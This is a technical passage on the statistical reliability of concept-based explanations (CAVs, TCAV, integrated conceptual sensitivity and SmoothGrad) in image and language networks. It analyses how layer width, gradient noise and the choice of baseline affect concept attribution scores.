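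The formula holds for any fitting method whose fitted vector scatters around its limit in a bell curve, not only for the difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the sensitivity then also scatters around its limit in a bell curve, with variance $g^\top\Sigma_\beta\, g/N$ for large *N*. The proof uses only the linearity of the dot product with a fixed gradient. Schnoor and colleagues found a roughly 1/*N* decline in variance using labelled bird photographs and a network built on ResNet-18. They recomputed difference-of-means CAVs 250 times at each of three sample sizes between 40 and 400.

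Wenkmann and Garreau, however, keep the concept examples fixed, so their variance omits the error from sampling those examples. In the worked example, unlimited references reduce the chance of a wrong sign only from 7.9 to 2.3 per cent. An analyst whose concept examples give the wrong sign will then get it every time they reuse those examples.

Schnoor and colleagues turn the variance into a probability for each image. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity and all true values are equally plausible beforehand, then

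$$P(\text{true sensitivity} > 0 \mid S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. An observed sensitivity of 0.2 with τ = 0.14 gives a 92 per cent chance that the concept really raises the class output. This is a useful number to have next to a sensitivity, but it is probably too confident for wide layers. If most true sensitivities there are close to zero, the assumption that all values are equally plausible is wrong, and the correct probability is nearer to 50 per cent.

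### When a wide layer also damages the signs

The constant 8 per cent in the table depends on several assumptions:

- The gradient keeps a cosine of 0.05 with the true direction at every width.
- The true shift keeps its length of 4.
- The noise is equally strong in all directions.
- The image being explained is not one of the examples, so its gradient is unrelated to the CAV's error.
- The gradient itself is exact.

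The assumption about the cosine is probably the most important. Two unrelated directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√*d*, which is 0.1 at 100 dimensions but only 0.0016 at 400,000. A cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable in the narrow layer but more than thirty times the chance level in the wide one. For the cosine to stay constant, the class output must depend on the concept far more than on an average direction, by a margin that grows with the layer's width.

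Suppose instead that the wider layer has more outputs that affect the class but are unrelated to the concept. In a shallow layer, these might be edges and colours all over the picture. The gradient gets longer while its dot product with δ stays the same, so the cosine between them falls. If the cosine falls in proportion to 1/√*d*, from 0.05 at 100 dimensions to 0.005 at 10,000 and 0.0008 at 400,000, the probability of a wrong sign rises from 8 to 44 and then 49 per cent, which is little better than guessing.

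Repeating activations to widen a layer doesn't have this effect if the network uses all the copies equally. Real layers presumably lie between these cases. Alignment probably weakens in wide shallow layers, because a single early activation has little to do with any one concept, but we can't infer this from the number of outputs alone.

The chance of a wrong sign also depends on how noisy the directions containing the gradient are. In the layer from the previous section, 100 directions have a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. If the gradient lies entirely among the low-variance directions, the chance of a wrong sign is still 8 per cent. If it lies entirely among the high-variance ones, the standard deviation of the unscaled sensitivity rises from 0.14 to 4.5, and the chance of a wrong sign is 48 per cent. An analyst can judge whether the signs are reliable from the ratio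 of the sensitivity to its standard deviation, but not from the dimension or the typical angle between the CAV and the true direction, which are the same in both cases.

Shrinkage, by contrast, requires only that the number of examples stay fixed and the total variance grow faster than the squared shift. It matters when comparing the sizes of scores between layers, because a concept can look unimportant in a shallow layer just because its CAV is poor. Dividing a score by cos θ, estimated from the consistency of independent runs as before, roughly undoes the shrinkage. At 10,000 dimensions, dividing 0.014 by 0.27 gives the correct 0.05. The division also enlarges the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the signs more reliable.

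### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the directional derivatives, so it does not depend on their size. Schrouff and colleagues proposed a score whose size is meant to be informative for a single image, but it is more sensitive to errors in the CAV.

It builds on integrated gradients, which usually scores individual pixels. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input image. Each pixel's score is its change from the baseline times its average gradient along the path. The scores add up to the change in the network's output between the baseline and the image. Averaging helps because the gradient at the image itself may be almost zero when the network is confident.

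Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) applies the same calculation to the direction of a CAV. If $a$ stands for the image's activations at the chosen layer and $a'$ for those of the baseline, then

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big[(a-a')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v\; dt$$

where $h_k$ is now the predicted probability of class $k$. The bracket measures how much further along the CAV the image lies than the baseline, and the integral is the average sensitivity along the path. If a photograph lies 3 units further towards "striped" than the baseline, and each unit raises the zebra probability by 0.1 on average, the ICS is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. In practice, software approximates the integral from the gradients at 50 to 100 points. Unlike pixel scores, the ICS values of several concepts need not add up to the change in the prediction, because the CAVs may overlap or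 leave directions uncovered. A single ICS value can even exceed 1, though Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw this.

The result depends on the baseline, and they consider a range of them:

| Baseline | Where the path starts |
|---|---|
| Black, white or noise image | The activations of that image |
| Average or median image | The activations of an image averaged pixel by pixel, or of the pixel-by-pixel median |
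| Entropy-maximizing | Nearby activations for which the network is undecided |
| Concept-forgetting | The image's own activations, moved back along the CAV by an amount λ |
| Concept-occluding | The image's own activations, moved back along the CAV to the classifier's boundary |

A network may favour one class even when the image is blank. Schrouff and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes vertical from horizontal bars. It gave a white image a 100 per cent probability of showing a vertical bar, and a black image 62 per cent. Noise images averaged 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 41 points because the network was often confident that they showed one or the other. Only the entropy-maximizing baseline gave 50 per cent, as it is designed to do.

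### Why ICS loses the square of the cosine

ICS has an exact formula for the last layer of a two-class network. The network predicts $\sigma(z)$ with $z = w\cdot a + b$, where $w$ holds the class weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

1. The entropy-maximizing baseline is the nearest point at which $z = 0$ and the prediction is 0.5. The path from there to the image runs parallel to $w$, with $a - a' = z\,w/\|w\|^2$. The distance along the CAV is therefore $z\,(v\cdot w)/\|w\|^2$.
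2. The sensitivity at any point on the path is the slope of σ times $v\cdot w$. The average slope between 0 and $z$ is $(\sigma(z)-0.5)/z$, so the average sensitivity is $(v\cdot w)(\sigma(z)-0.5)/z$.
3. Multiply the two results, and $z$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \left(\frac{v\cdot w}{\|w\|}\right)^2\big(\sigma(z)-0.5\big)$$

The bracket is the cosine between the CAV and the class weights. It is squared because ICS uses the CAV twice, once for the distance and once for the sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues themselves warn that a poor estimate of the CAV could make the score "dramatically small".

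Suppose the class weights point exactly along the true concept direction, and the network gives an image a probability of 0.95. A perfect CAV yields an ICS of 0.45. If the estimated CAV has a cosine of 0.27 with the true direction, as in the worked example at 10,000 dimensions, the ICS falls to 0.033, about 7 per cent of its true value. The ordinary sensitivity falls only to 27 per cent of its true value.

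| Dimension *d* | Share of the sensitivity left | Share of the ICS left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 89% |
| 2,048 | 53% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 7% |
| 400,000 | 4% | 0.2% |

The second row has the width of ResNet-50's final pooled layer, so the loss can be serious even at the end of a network.

Squaring also means that reversing the CAV leaves this version of ICS unchanged. The sign of the score depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 0.5. That makes sense for a score that measures a contribution relative to a baseline, since an image's prediction can be high because a concept that would lower it is absent. But the sign therefore can't show whether a CAV points the wrong way.

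The noise also doesn't average out over repeated runs, because a squared error is never negative. If the class weights have a cosine of only 0.05 with the true direction, as the gradient did earlier, a third of the average ICS comes from noise, regardless of the dimension.

The exact formula does not hold in shallow layers, where the rest of the network is far from linear, but much the same loss occurs there. If the CAV's error is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to the truth, and the baseline does not depend on the CAV, then on average

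$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ICS}] \approx \cos^2\theta\;\mathrm{ICS}_{\text{true}} + \sin^2\theta\;\frac{h_k(a)-h_k(a')-\mathrm{ICS}_{\text{true}}}{d-1}$$

This follows from substituting the split of $\hat v$ into the definition of ICS and averaging over $r$. In a wide layer, the second term is negligible unless the true ICS is also tiny, which leaves the true score times the squared cosine. Schrouff and colleagues similarly argue that in shallow layers, the dot products shrink and ICS goes to zero as the CAVs scatter more. This explains small scores but does not by itself imply wrong signs.

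The concept-forgetting baseline behaves differently. The path from $a' = a - \lambda v$ to the image runs along the CAV itself, so the whole change in the prediction belongs to the concept:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v)$$

For a unit CAV and a small λ, this is about λ times the ordinary sensitivity. The score then shrinks by one factor of the cosine instead of two, and its sign can flip just as the sensitivity's can. This fits the ResNet-50 experiments of Schrouff and colleagues, where scores in the middle of the network vanished with the entropy-maximizing baseline but not with this one, although those experiments also used a large λ of 100. They point out that λ must be chosen carefully. If it is too small, every concept gets a score near zero, and if it is too large, moving along almost any direction changes the prediction, so every concept looks relevant.

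Moving activations along a CAV may also not correspond to any realistic change in the image. Schrouff and colleagues mirrored an image's activations across the CAV's boundary, which reverses the classification of whether the concept is present. They could find an input with those mirrored activations that looked identical to the original and for which the network made the same prediction.

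## Unstable gradients in shallow layers and the effect of smoothing

The gradient can change sharply between two photographs that look identical, and it tends to change more in shallow layers. This makes it a second source of error in a concept sensitivity, besides the CAV, which is the only source considered so far.

### Why the gradient jumps

ResNet-50 and many other image networks use rectifiers (ReLUs), units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. A unit's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Software computes the gradient at a layer by working backwards from the class output, multiplying by the weights and these slopes at every step. When a small change to the image switches a unit on or off, the gradient abruptly gains or loses the contribution of every path through that unit.

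Suppose the class output depends on one activation *a* as 5·ReLU(*a* − 1) − 8·ReLU(*a* − 1.01). At *a* = 1.005, only the first unit is on and the slope is 5. At *a* = 1.015, both are on and the slope is −3. The output rises only from 0.025 to 0.035, but the gradient changes sign. Layers further from the output have more units between them and the output that can switch on or off.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) showed such jumps in the gradients of a trained network. They moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a noisy version that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative of the class output with respect to a single pixel fluctuated widely.

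Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that, in a plain network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients of two typical inputs is 1/2^*L*, where *L* is the number of layers between the gradient and the output. Ten layers from the output, the correlation is about 0.001. It halves with each layer because half the units are active for one input and a quarter are active for both, so a path that is active for the first input has a one in two chance per layer of staying active for the second.

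The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√*L*, in networks like ResNet-50, which have skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past a block of layers) and batch normalization (a rescaling of activations). These results describe untrained networks and unrelated inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so their formulas explain the trend but do not predict its size in a trained classifier.

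The steps that shrink the grid of positions also add noise. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves over an image two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is +1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, a regular pattern that doesn't depend on the image. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, sends the whole gradient to that activation's position. A slight change to the image can change which activation is largest and so move the gradient to a different position.

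In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much the gradient varies from one position to the next in a version of ResNet-50 and in VGG16, an older convolutional network. This variation jumped at each max-pooling step, in both trained and untrained networks, and average pooling reduced it. When they filtered it out, the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well, so much of the variation is probably noise. Filtering helped less in a Vision Transformer, which has no max-pooling.

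### Averaging the gradients of noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. It works with a CAV in the same way as an ordinary gradient does:

$$S^{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = v \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla h\big(f_l(x+\varepsilon_i)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

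Here *M* is the number of copies and σ is the strength of the noise. Because the dot product is linear, the smoothed sensitivity is the average of the concept sensitivities of the noisy copies. Suppose these sensitivities have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A single copy then has a negative sensitivity about 34 per cent of the time, while the average of 50 independent copies is negative only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

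Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest pictures with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged this by eye because they had no correct answer to compare the pictures with.

Averaging helps because it suppresses the fast ripples that differentiation magnifies. The slope of a ripple sin(ω*x*) is ω cos(ω*x*), so a ripple with a height of only 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000 can change the slope by 10. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which nearly removes it when σω is large. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of both effects.

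The smoothed score measures something slightly different from the unsmoothed score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the average over noisy inputs. With a CAV, the score is the rate at which the class output, averaged over the noisy copies, changes as all their activations move along the CAV. If the noise hides the stripes, the score no longer explains the original photograph well. Noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, which adds further errors, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024).

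Averaging along a path, as ICS does, addresses a different problem: the near-zero gradients of a very confident network, which all 50 noisy copies may share. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses such a path at an intermediate layer, together with a pooled CAV. For ordinary pixel scores in ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging:

| Method | Change in the explanation after slight noise (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
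|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Faithfulness measures how quickly the prediction changes when the highest-scoring pixels are removed or restored first. SmoothGrad made explanations about three times as stable but only slightly more faithful, and path averaging did not make them more stable. The ranking may differ in other settings, since *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients, a path-averaging method, the most reliable of the methods it compared in language and vision-language models.

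### How much smoothing changes concept attributions

Mikriukov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on concept attributions in two trained networks, ResNet-50 and YOLOv5. YOLOv5 is a detector that draws boxes around objects and labels them. For each attribution, they computed the sensitivity with the plain gradient and then with SmoothGrad, which used 50 noisy copies and 10 per cent noise.

In ResNet-50, they scored 500 images for each of three concepts ("stripes", "zigzags" and "dots"), which gives 1,500 attributions in each of seven layers. In YOLOv5, they scored 712 boxes for each of "head", "torso" and "legs", which gives 2,136 attributions in each of ten layers. A detector makes many predictions per image, so they used the same box's class output for all the noisy copies.

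They report two measures. Sign agreement is the share of attributions that have the same sign with both gradients. The relative deviation, which they call concept attribution deviation, is the total change in the sensitivities divided by their total size:

$$\mathrm{CAD} = \frac{\sum |S^{\mathrm{plain}} - S^{\mathrm{SG}}|}{\sum |S^{\mathrm{plain}}|}$$

The sums run over concepts and repeated CAVs. If three plain sensitivities are 2, −1 and 1 and the smoothed ones are 1.5, −1.2 and 1.1, the deviation is 0.8/4, or 20 per cent, and the sign agreement is 100 per cent. Multiplying every sensitivity by the same factor changes neither measure, so a poor CAV does not lower the deviation just by shrinking the sensitivities.

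The ResNet-50 results, from the shallowest tested layer to the deepest, were:

| Layer | Deviation, full CAV | Same sign, full CAV | Deviation, pooled CAV | Same sign, pooled CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, block 2 | 31.3% | 90% | 20.7% | 92% |
| Stage 2, block 1 | 17.5% | 95% | 13.6% | 96% |
| Stage 2, block 3 | 19.5% | 94% | 14.1% | 96% |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 18.0% | 95% | 14.4% | 96% |
| Stage 3, block 5 | 12.8% | 96% | 10.5% | 97% |
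| Stage 4, block 1 | 5.8% | 98% | 6.0% | 98% |
| Stage 4, block 3 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |

The near-perfect agreement in the last row is unsurprising, because only one layer of rectifiers lies between those activations and the class output. In YOLOv5, the deviation for full CAVs stayed between 27 and 31 per cent across the first six layers, then fell to between 11 and 16 per cent in the last four. The fifth layer had both the highest deviation and the lowest sign agreement, 91 per cent.

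The pooled CAVs help separate the effect of depth from that of dimensionality. Each has one dimension per channel, so their dimensionality rises from 256 in the shallowest tested ResNet layer to 2,048 in the deepest. The deviation still falls from 20.7 to 0.6 per cent, so high CAV dimensionality cannot explain the larger deviation in shallow layers.

Width may still explain why full CAVs do worse than pooled ones in the shallow layers. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater stability of pooled CAVs, and the worked example with 400,000 dimensions shows how this could happen. Adding random noise with the same norm as the gradient, spread evenly over all dimensions, changes the sensitivity by about 1/√400,000, or 0.0016. That is 3 per cent of the 0.05 that a perfect CAV gives, but about 70 per cent of the 0.002 that the estimated CAV gives on average. Pooling also averages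 the gradient over positions, which cancels some of the fine-grained noise.

### Is the effect minimal?

Mikriukov and colleagues call the negative effect of gradient instability "minimal". This seems about right for scores that cover a whole class. In the shallowest ResNet layer, SmoothGrad changed the sign of 146 of the 1,500 attributions with full CAVs, but the changes were in both directions, so the share of positive attributions rose only from 48.9 per cent with the plain gradient to 49.8 per cent with SmoothGrad. These figures combine three concepts, so the TCAV score of a single concept could have changed more.

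A one in ten chance that smoothing reverses the sign is harder to dismiss for a single image. Mikriukov and colleagues advise smoothing in the shallow layers of large networks such as ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, although they did not test those networks. Smoothing with 50 copies takes more than 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

Mikriukov and colleagues also left out the shallowest layers, which mostly encode colours and textures, because their study was about more complex concepts. In ResNet-50, the untested layers include the first convolution and the only max-pooling step. Backpropagating through that step might well make the gradient noisier, so the 31.3 per cent is not an upper limit.

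The two measures also don't show which gradient is right. A network may respond differently to noisy copies of an input than to the input itself, in which case SmoothGrad changes the score without correcting an error. The two gradients can agree perfectly even if both miss the effect of a concept.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, compared concept sensitivities with measured changes in a network's predictions. They trained the network to detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, so the network could use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each image by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction changed. The ordinary concept sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.09 with these changes, indistinguishable from chance. When they instead moved the activations a fixed distance along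 the CAV and measured the change in the output, the correlation was 0.85.

The CAV in this test was evidently good enough, and Pfau and colleagues blame the gradient approximation. A finite step avoids the problem because its effect depends on the average gradient along the step. Its advantage was smaller on pictures of clothes with artificial textures, where the finite step ranked 64 per cent of image pairs correctly and the gradient 53 per cent. Pfau and colleagues did not try SmoothGrad, so we don't know how much of the gap it would have closed.

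Smoothing cannot correct a wrong CAV, since all 50 copies use the same one. In the earlier worked example, the 8 per cent chance of a wrong sign would remain even with a perfect gradient. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a CAV can also be wrong for reasons largely unrelated to sampling noise. They collected images that a ResNet-50 CAV wrongly classified as showing a concept, and trained a second CAV on these false positives. This second CAV detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy despite being trained on no examples of it, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary CAV. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary CAVs probably relied heavily on things that merely tend to appear alongside the concept.

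### Recent work on gradient errors

Most recent work on gradient noise concerns pixels or the internal parts of language models. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reweights the gradients along a path to suppress noise in scores for individual input features. Schnoor and colleagues treat the network as deterministic in their theory of the TCAV score and attribute the score's randomness to the choice of images and the CAV. Under this theory, a jump in the gradient between two near-identical photographs counts as variation between images.

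The closest parallel is attribution patching, which estimates how much a component of a language model matters. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient and δ, the change in the component's activations between two inputs. This is the same calculation as a concept sensitivity, with δ in place of the CAV. Researchers can check the estimate by making the change and observing the output, which is accurate but slow.

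*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimated and true effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. The main cause was the nonlinearity of the later layers, as in image networks, but the errors did not simply grow towards the input. In one 24-layer model completing sentences with the right name, they clustered in layers 11 to 15. Path averaging cut the error from 18 to 3 per cent in one case, but only from 69 to 64 per cent in another.

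Results can also differ sharply between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the gradient estimate with the effect of the real intervention in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in one model. In the other it was 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. The high sign agreement in ResNet-50 and YOLOv5 therefore may not carry over to other networks.

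Zhang and Wang detect unreliable estimates by using second derivatives to calculate how fast the gradient changes along δ. This suits language models with smooth units, but in a network of rectifiers, the second derivatives of the class output are zero almost everywhere and would miss the jumps in the gradient. In such a network, an analyst can check a concept sensitivity by taking a few finite steps of different lengths along the CAV. Pfau and colleagues took one such step.

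## Is dimension the cause? Experiments and rival explanations

In a controlled test, concept scores shrink when a CAV is trained on too few examples per dimension. Whether this explains why scores get worse in layers closer to the input of a real network is less certain. Shallow layers also differ from deep ones in what they encode and in how the rest of the network uses it, and experiments have only partly separated these causes.

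### Two datasets with known answers

Nobody knows how much "striped" matters to an ordinary image classifier, so Schrouff and colleagues tested their scores on images for which they could work out the right answer.

The first dataset, BARS, contains noisy images of 100 by 100 pixels with bars that are red or green and horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. One small three-layer network learned to classify orientation, and a second learned to classify colour. The first network encodes colour but does not use it. Changing the bar's colour moved its output by only 0.001 on average, so a correct attribution should give colour a score near zero. Yet CAVs for colour separated red from green perfectly in all three of its layers, and in two of them the ordinary TCAV scores wrongly suggested that colour affected the output.

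The second dataset, BAM, consists of images of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, such as a backpack in a bamboo forest. It combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene in balanced numbers, so that neither predicts the other. Schrouff and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The concept "bedroom" should therefore affect the scene network's predictions but not the object network's.

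They measure this difference with the model contrast score:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = T_{C,C}(F_1) - \max_k T_{C,k}(F_2)$$

Here $T_{C,k}(F)$ is the score of concept *C* for class *k* in network *F*. $F_1$ is trained to recognize *C*, and $F_2$ is trained on the other task. If "bedroom" has an average ICS of 0.90 for the bedroom class in the scene network, and its highest score for any class in the object network is 0.02, the contrast is 0.88. A higher contrast is better for ICS, but the ideal contrast for the ordinary TCAV score is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. The researchers refit each CAV on many resampled sets of examples and report the median contrast with a 95 per cent interval.

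Because the measure subtracts a maximum, it penalizes noisy CAVs heavily. If an irrelevant concept gets random scores around zero for ten classes, the largest score is almost certainly positive, and subtracting it lowers the contrast.

### Fewer examples per dimension

On BARS, lowering the n/d ratio from 30 to 0.1 cut the contrast for ICS from 45 to 15 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that the curse of dimensionality affects concept scores. The images and the task stayed the same, so the loss cannot come from a difference between shallow and deep layers.

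The size of the loss also fits the earlier theory, in which ICS shrinks with the squared cosine between the CAV and the true direction. If every activation has unit noise and half of the *n* examples show the concept, the squared cosine is about $\|\delta\|^2/(\|\delta\|^2 + 4d/n)$. A drop from 45 to 15 per cent requires a squared shift $\|\delta\|^2$ of about 20. We can use this value to estimate what would happen at the much lower ratios of a real network.

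| n/d ratio | Where ResNet-50 has this ratio, with 100 + 100 examples | Predicted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Nowhere | 45% |
| 0.1 | Final pooling | 15% |
| 0.002 | Stage 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.00025 | Stage 1 | 0.06% |

The lowest ratio in the BARS test is therefore about equal to the highest ratio at any layer of ResNet-50, and the ratio in the first stage is another 400 times lower. Schrouff and colleagues mention scores below 0.1 per cent in larger models with few concept images, which is about what the last row predicts. The match may be a coincidence, because the true shift in a convolutional layer probably grows with the width, which would make the loss smaller.

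They report the two contrasts without intervals and give only the ratio, not the number of examples or dimensions. The width of a trained layer is fixed, so they presumably varied the number of examples. If so, the test shows that CAVs get worse with fewer examples, as almost any statistical estimate does, but not that extra dimensions do the same harm when the number of examples stays constant.

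BARS also provides weak evidence about depth. On the full test set, the median ICS contrast for orientation fell from 0.46 in the first layer to 0.35 in the third with the entropy-maximizing baseline, but rose from 0.36 to 0.42 with a black image. The contrast therefore did not consistently decrease towards the input. However, the network has only three layers, so it hardly has shallow layers in the usual sense.

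### Scores by layer in ResNet-50

On BAM, the contrast does fall steeply towards the input. The table shows the medians and 95 per cent intervals for ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline. The shallowest layer tested is the output of stage 2, which the original paper calls conv3.

| Concept | Stage 2 (conv3) | Stage 3 (conv4) | Stage 4 (conv5) | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.17) | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.24) | 0.61 (0.45 to 0.71) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
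| Bird | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.21) | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.19) | 0.49 (0.30 to 0.62) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.77) |
| Dog | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bamboo forest | 0.25 (−0.01 to 0.54) | 0.53 (0.35 to 0.68) | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.86) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) |
| Bedroom | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |
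| Bowling alley | 0.11 (−0.14 to 0.33) | 0.31 (0.08 to 0.57) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.74) | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) |

The intervals are also much wider in the shallow layers. At stage 2, five of the six include zero, so an analyst who fitted a single CAV there could easily conclude that the bedroom concept has no effect on the output of a network trained to recognize bedrooms.

The pattern does not follow the layer widths very closely, though. From stage 2 to stage 4, the dimension falls by a factor of four. With this baseline, the score should scale roughly with the cosine, which doubles when a wide layer becomes four times narrower, so the medians should roughly double. Instead, the median for "bedroom" rises sevenfold, and the median for "backpack" rises from about zero to 0.61. From stage 4 to the last layer, the dimension falls by a factor of at least about 50, yet the medians rise by only 0.14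 to 0.27.

This comparison is rough because the scores cannot rise much once they approach 1, the intervals at stage 2 are wide enough to almost allow a doubling for the scenes, and the step of λ = 100 is too large for the small-step formula to be accurate. Even so, it would be surprising if width alone produced such a sharp rise between stages 2 and 4.

Schrouff and colleagues suspected two causes, the higher dimension of the CAVs and a poorer projection of the integrated gradients onto them, but followed up only the first. The second deserves attention because the choice of baseline changes the results so much. At stage 4, a black-image baseline gave median contrasts of 0.04 to 0.08, which is 8 to 19 times lower than the table's values for the same concepts. The layer's dimension cannot explain that difference, because the layer is the same. Moreover, when they enlarged the CAV training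 sets by augmentation, the deeper layers benefited more than the shallow ones.

The ordinary TCAV score shows no such decline towards the input. Its median contrast for "bedroom" was 0.55 at stage 2, close to the ideal of 0.5, and 0.00 in the last layer. For "backpack" at stage 4, the interval ran from 0 to 1. Nicolson and colleagues explain that late layers can be this erratic because the gradient is the same for every image if there is no nonlinearity between the layer and the class output. All images' sensitivities to a given CAV then have the same sign, so each CAV gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. An irrelevant concept gets one or the other more or less at random, and the highest of its ten scores is usually 1.

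It also fits the earlier calculation that extra width can shrink a sensitivity without making its sign less reliable. An analyst who looks only at TCAV scores may therefore see little of the problem visible in ICS in shallow layers, and may see a different problem at the end of the network.

### Whether the layer encodes the concept at all

A CAV for "dog" cannot work in a layer that has no linear representation of dogs. Schrouff and colleagues checked for this problem by testing how well their CAVs classified new images. In shallow layers, the CAVs identified scenes very well but could not identify objects. They identified objects with high accuracy only in the deep layers of the object network. These results are for EfficientNet-B3, another convolutional network, and the team found similar results for ResNet-50.

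The near-zero contrasts for "backpack", "bird" and "dog" at stage 2 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of dimension. The network does not yet represent these concepts in a form that a linear classifier can find, and far more examples would not help much. Scenes are different because they have typical colours and textures across the whole picture, which early filters detect easily.

Scenes are the fairer test, and their scores fall too. "Bedroom" has a median score of 0.10 at stage 2, even though shallow layers separate scenes well. The theory predicts this combination of high separability and a weak score for a CAV that classifies accurately but points in a poor direction, so the scene results support the dimension hypothesis.

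But the later layers are another possible explanation. The shallow layers in this experiment kept the weights they had learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their activations, and hence the CAVs, are the same in the object network and the scene network apart from resampling, so the contrast can only come from what the later layers do with those activations. A scene network might recognize a bedroom from beds and lamps that it detects several layers after stage 2. Its response to a small change along a "bedroom" direction in stage 2 could then be weak or irregular even if that direction were exact.

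### Comparing layers of equal width

Transformers help to separate the effects of width and depth because their layers normally all have the same width. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted their variance curves, *a*/*N* + *b*, for ResNet-50, CLIP's image encoder, and the language model BERT, where they used concepts such as "positive adjectives". A larger *a* means that the CAV depends more on the choice of references.

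| Layers compared, shallow → deep | Width | *a*, logistic regression | *a*, support vector machine | *a*, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 2 → stage 3 | Halves | 7.71 → 5.58 | 3.01 → 2.12 | 7.24 → 4.13 |
| BERT, layer 2 → layer 4 | Same | 4.02 → 4.27 | 2.69 → 3.02 | 2.42 → 3.27 |
| CLIP, layer 4 → layer 8 | Same | 6.72 → 4.81 | not given | not given |

In ResNet-50 the constant falls by 28 to 43 per cent as the width halves, while in BERT it rises slightly at constant width. These first two rows suggest an effect of width, but depth, or something that changes with depth, can evidently have an effect of the same size. In CLIP the constant falls by 28 per cent from layer 4 to layer 8, exactly as much as in ResNet-50 for the same method, although the width presumably does not change.

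How to read these numbers depends on whether the researchers scaled every CAV to length one before computing the variance. If they did, the total could never exceed 1, however wide the layer, and would be roughly 1 minus the consistency between runs. The fitted curves suggest that they did, because the logistic regression values at 10 reference examples are all below 1 (0.87 for stage 2 of ResNet-50, 0.62 for stage 3 and 0.52 for both BERT layers). If they did not, the constants also depend on the size of the activations, and comparing layers is even weaker evidence about the effect of width.

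Their smallest network, which predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, gives another reason to doubt that dimension is the cause. It must have far fewer outputs per layer than ResNet-50, yet its constants for logistic regression are between 4.75 and 8.46, and the highest is above that of ResNet-50's stage 2. A narrow layer can give very unstable CAVs if the concept examples differ little from the references.

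About two thirds of the people in the data are men, so a random reference set already resembles a set of men. If the average activations of men and women differ by some vector Δ, the true shift for "male" is only about a third of Δ, while the shift for "female" is about two thirds of it. The smaller shift should make the "male" CAVs less stable, and they are. Their constant is 6.74 against 4.75 for "female" in this network's first hidden layer, and 8.46 against 6.82 in a later one. These figures fit the earlier formula, in which the angle depends on the squared shift relative to the total variance, and not on the dimension by itself.

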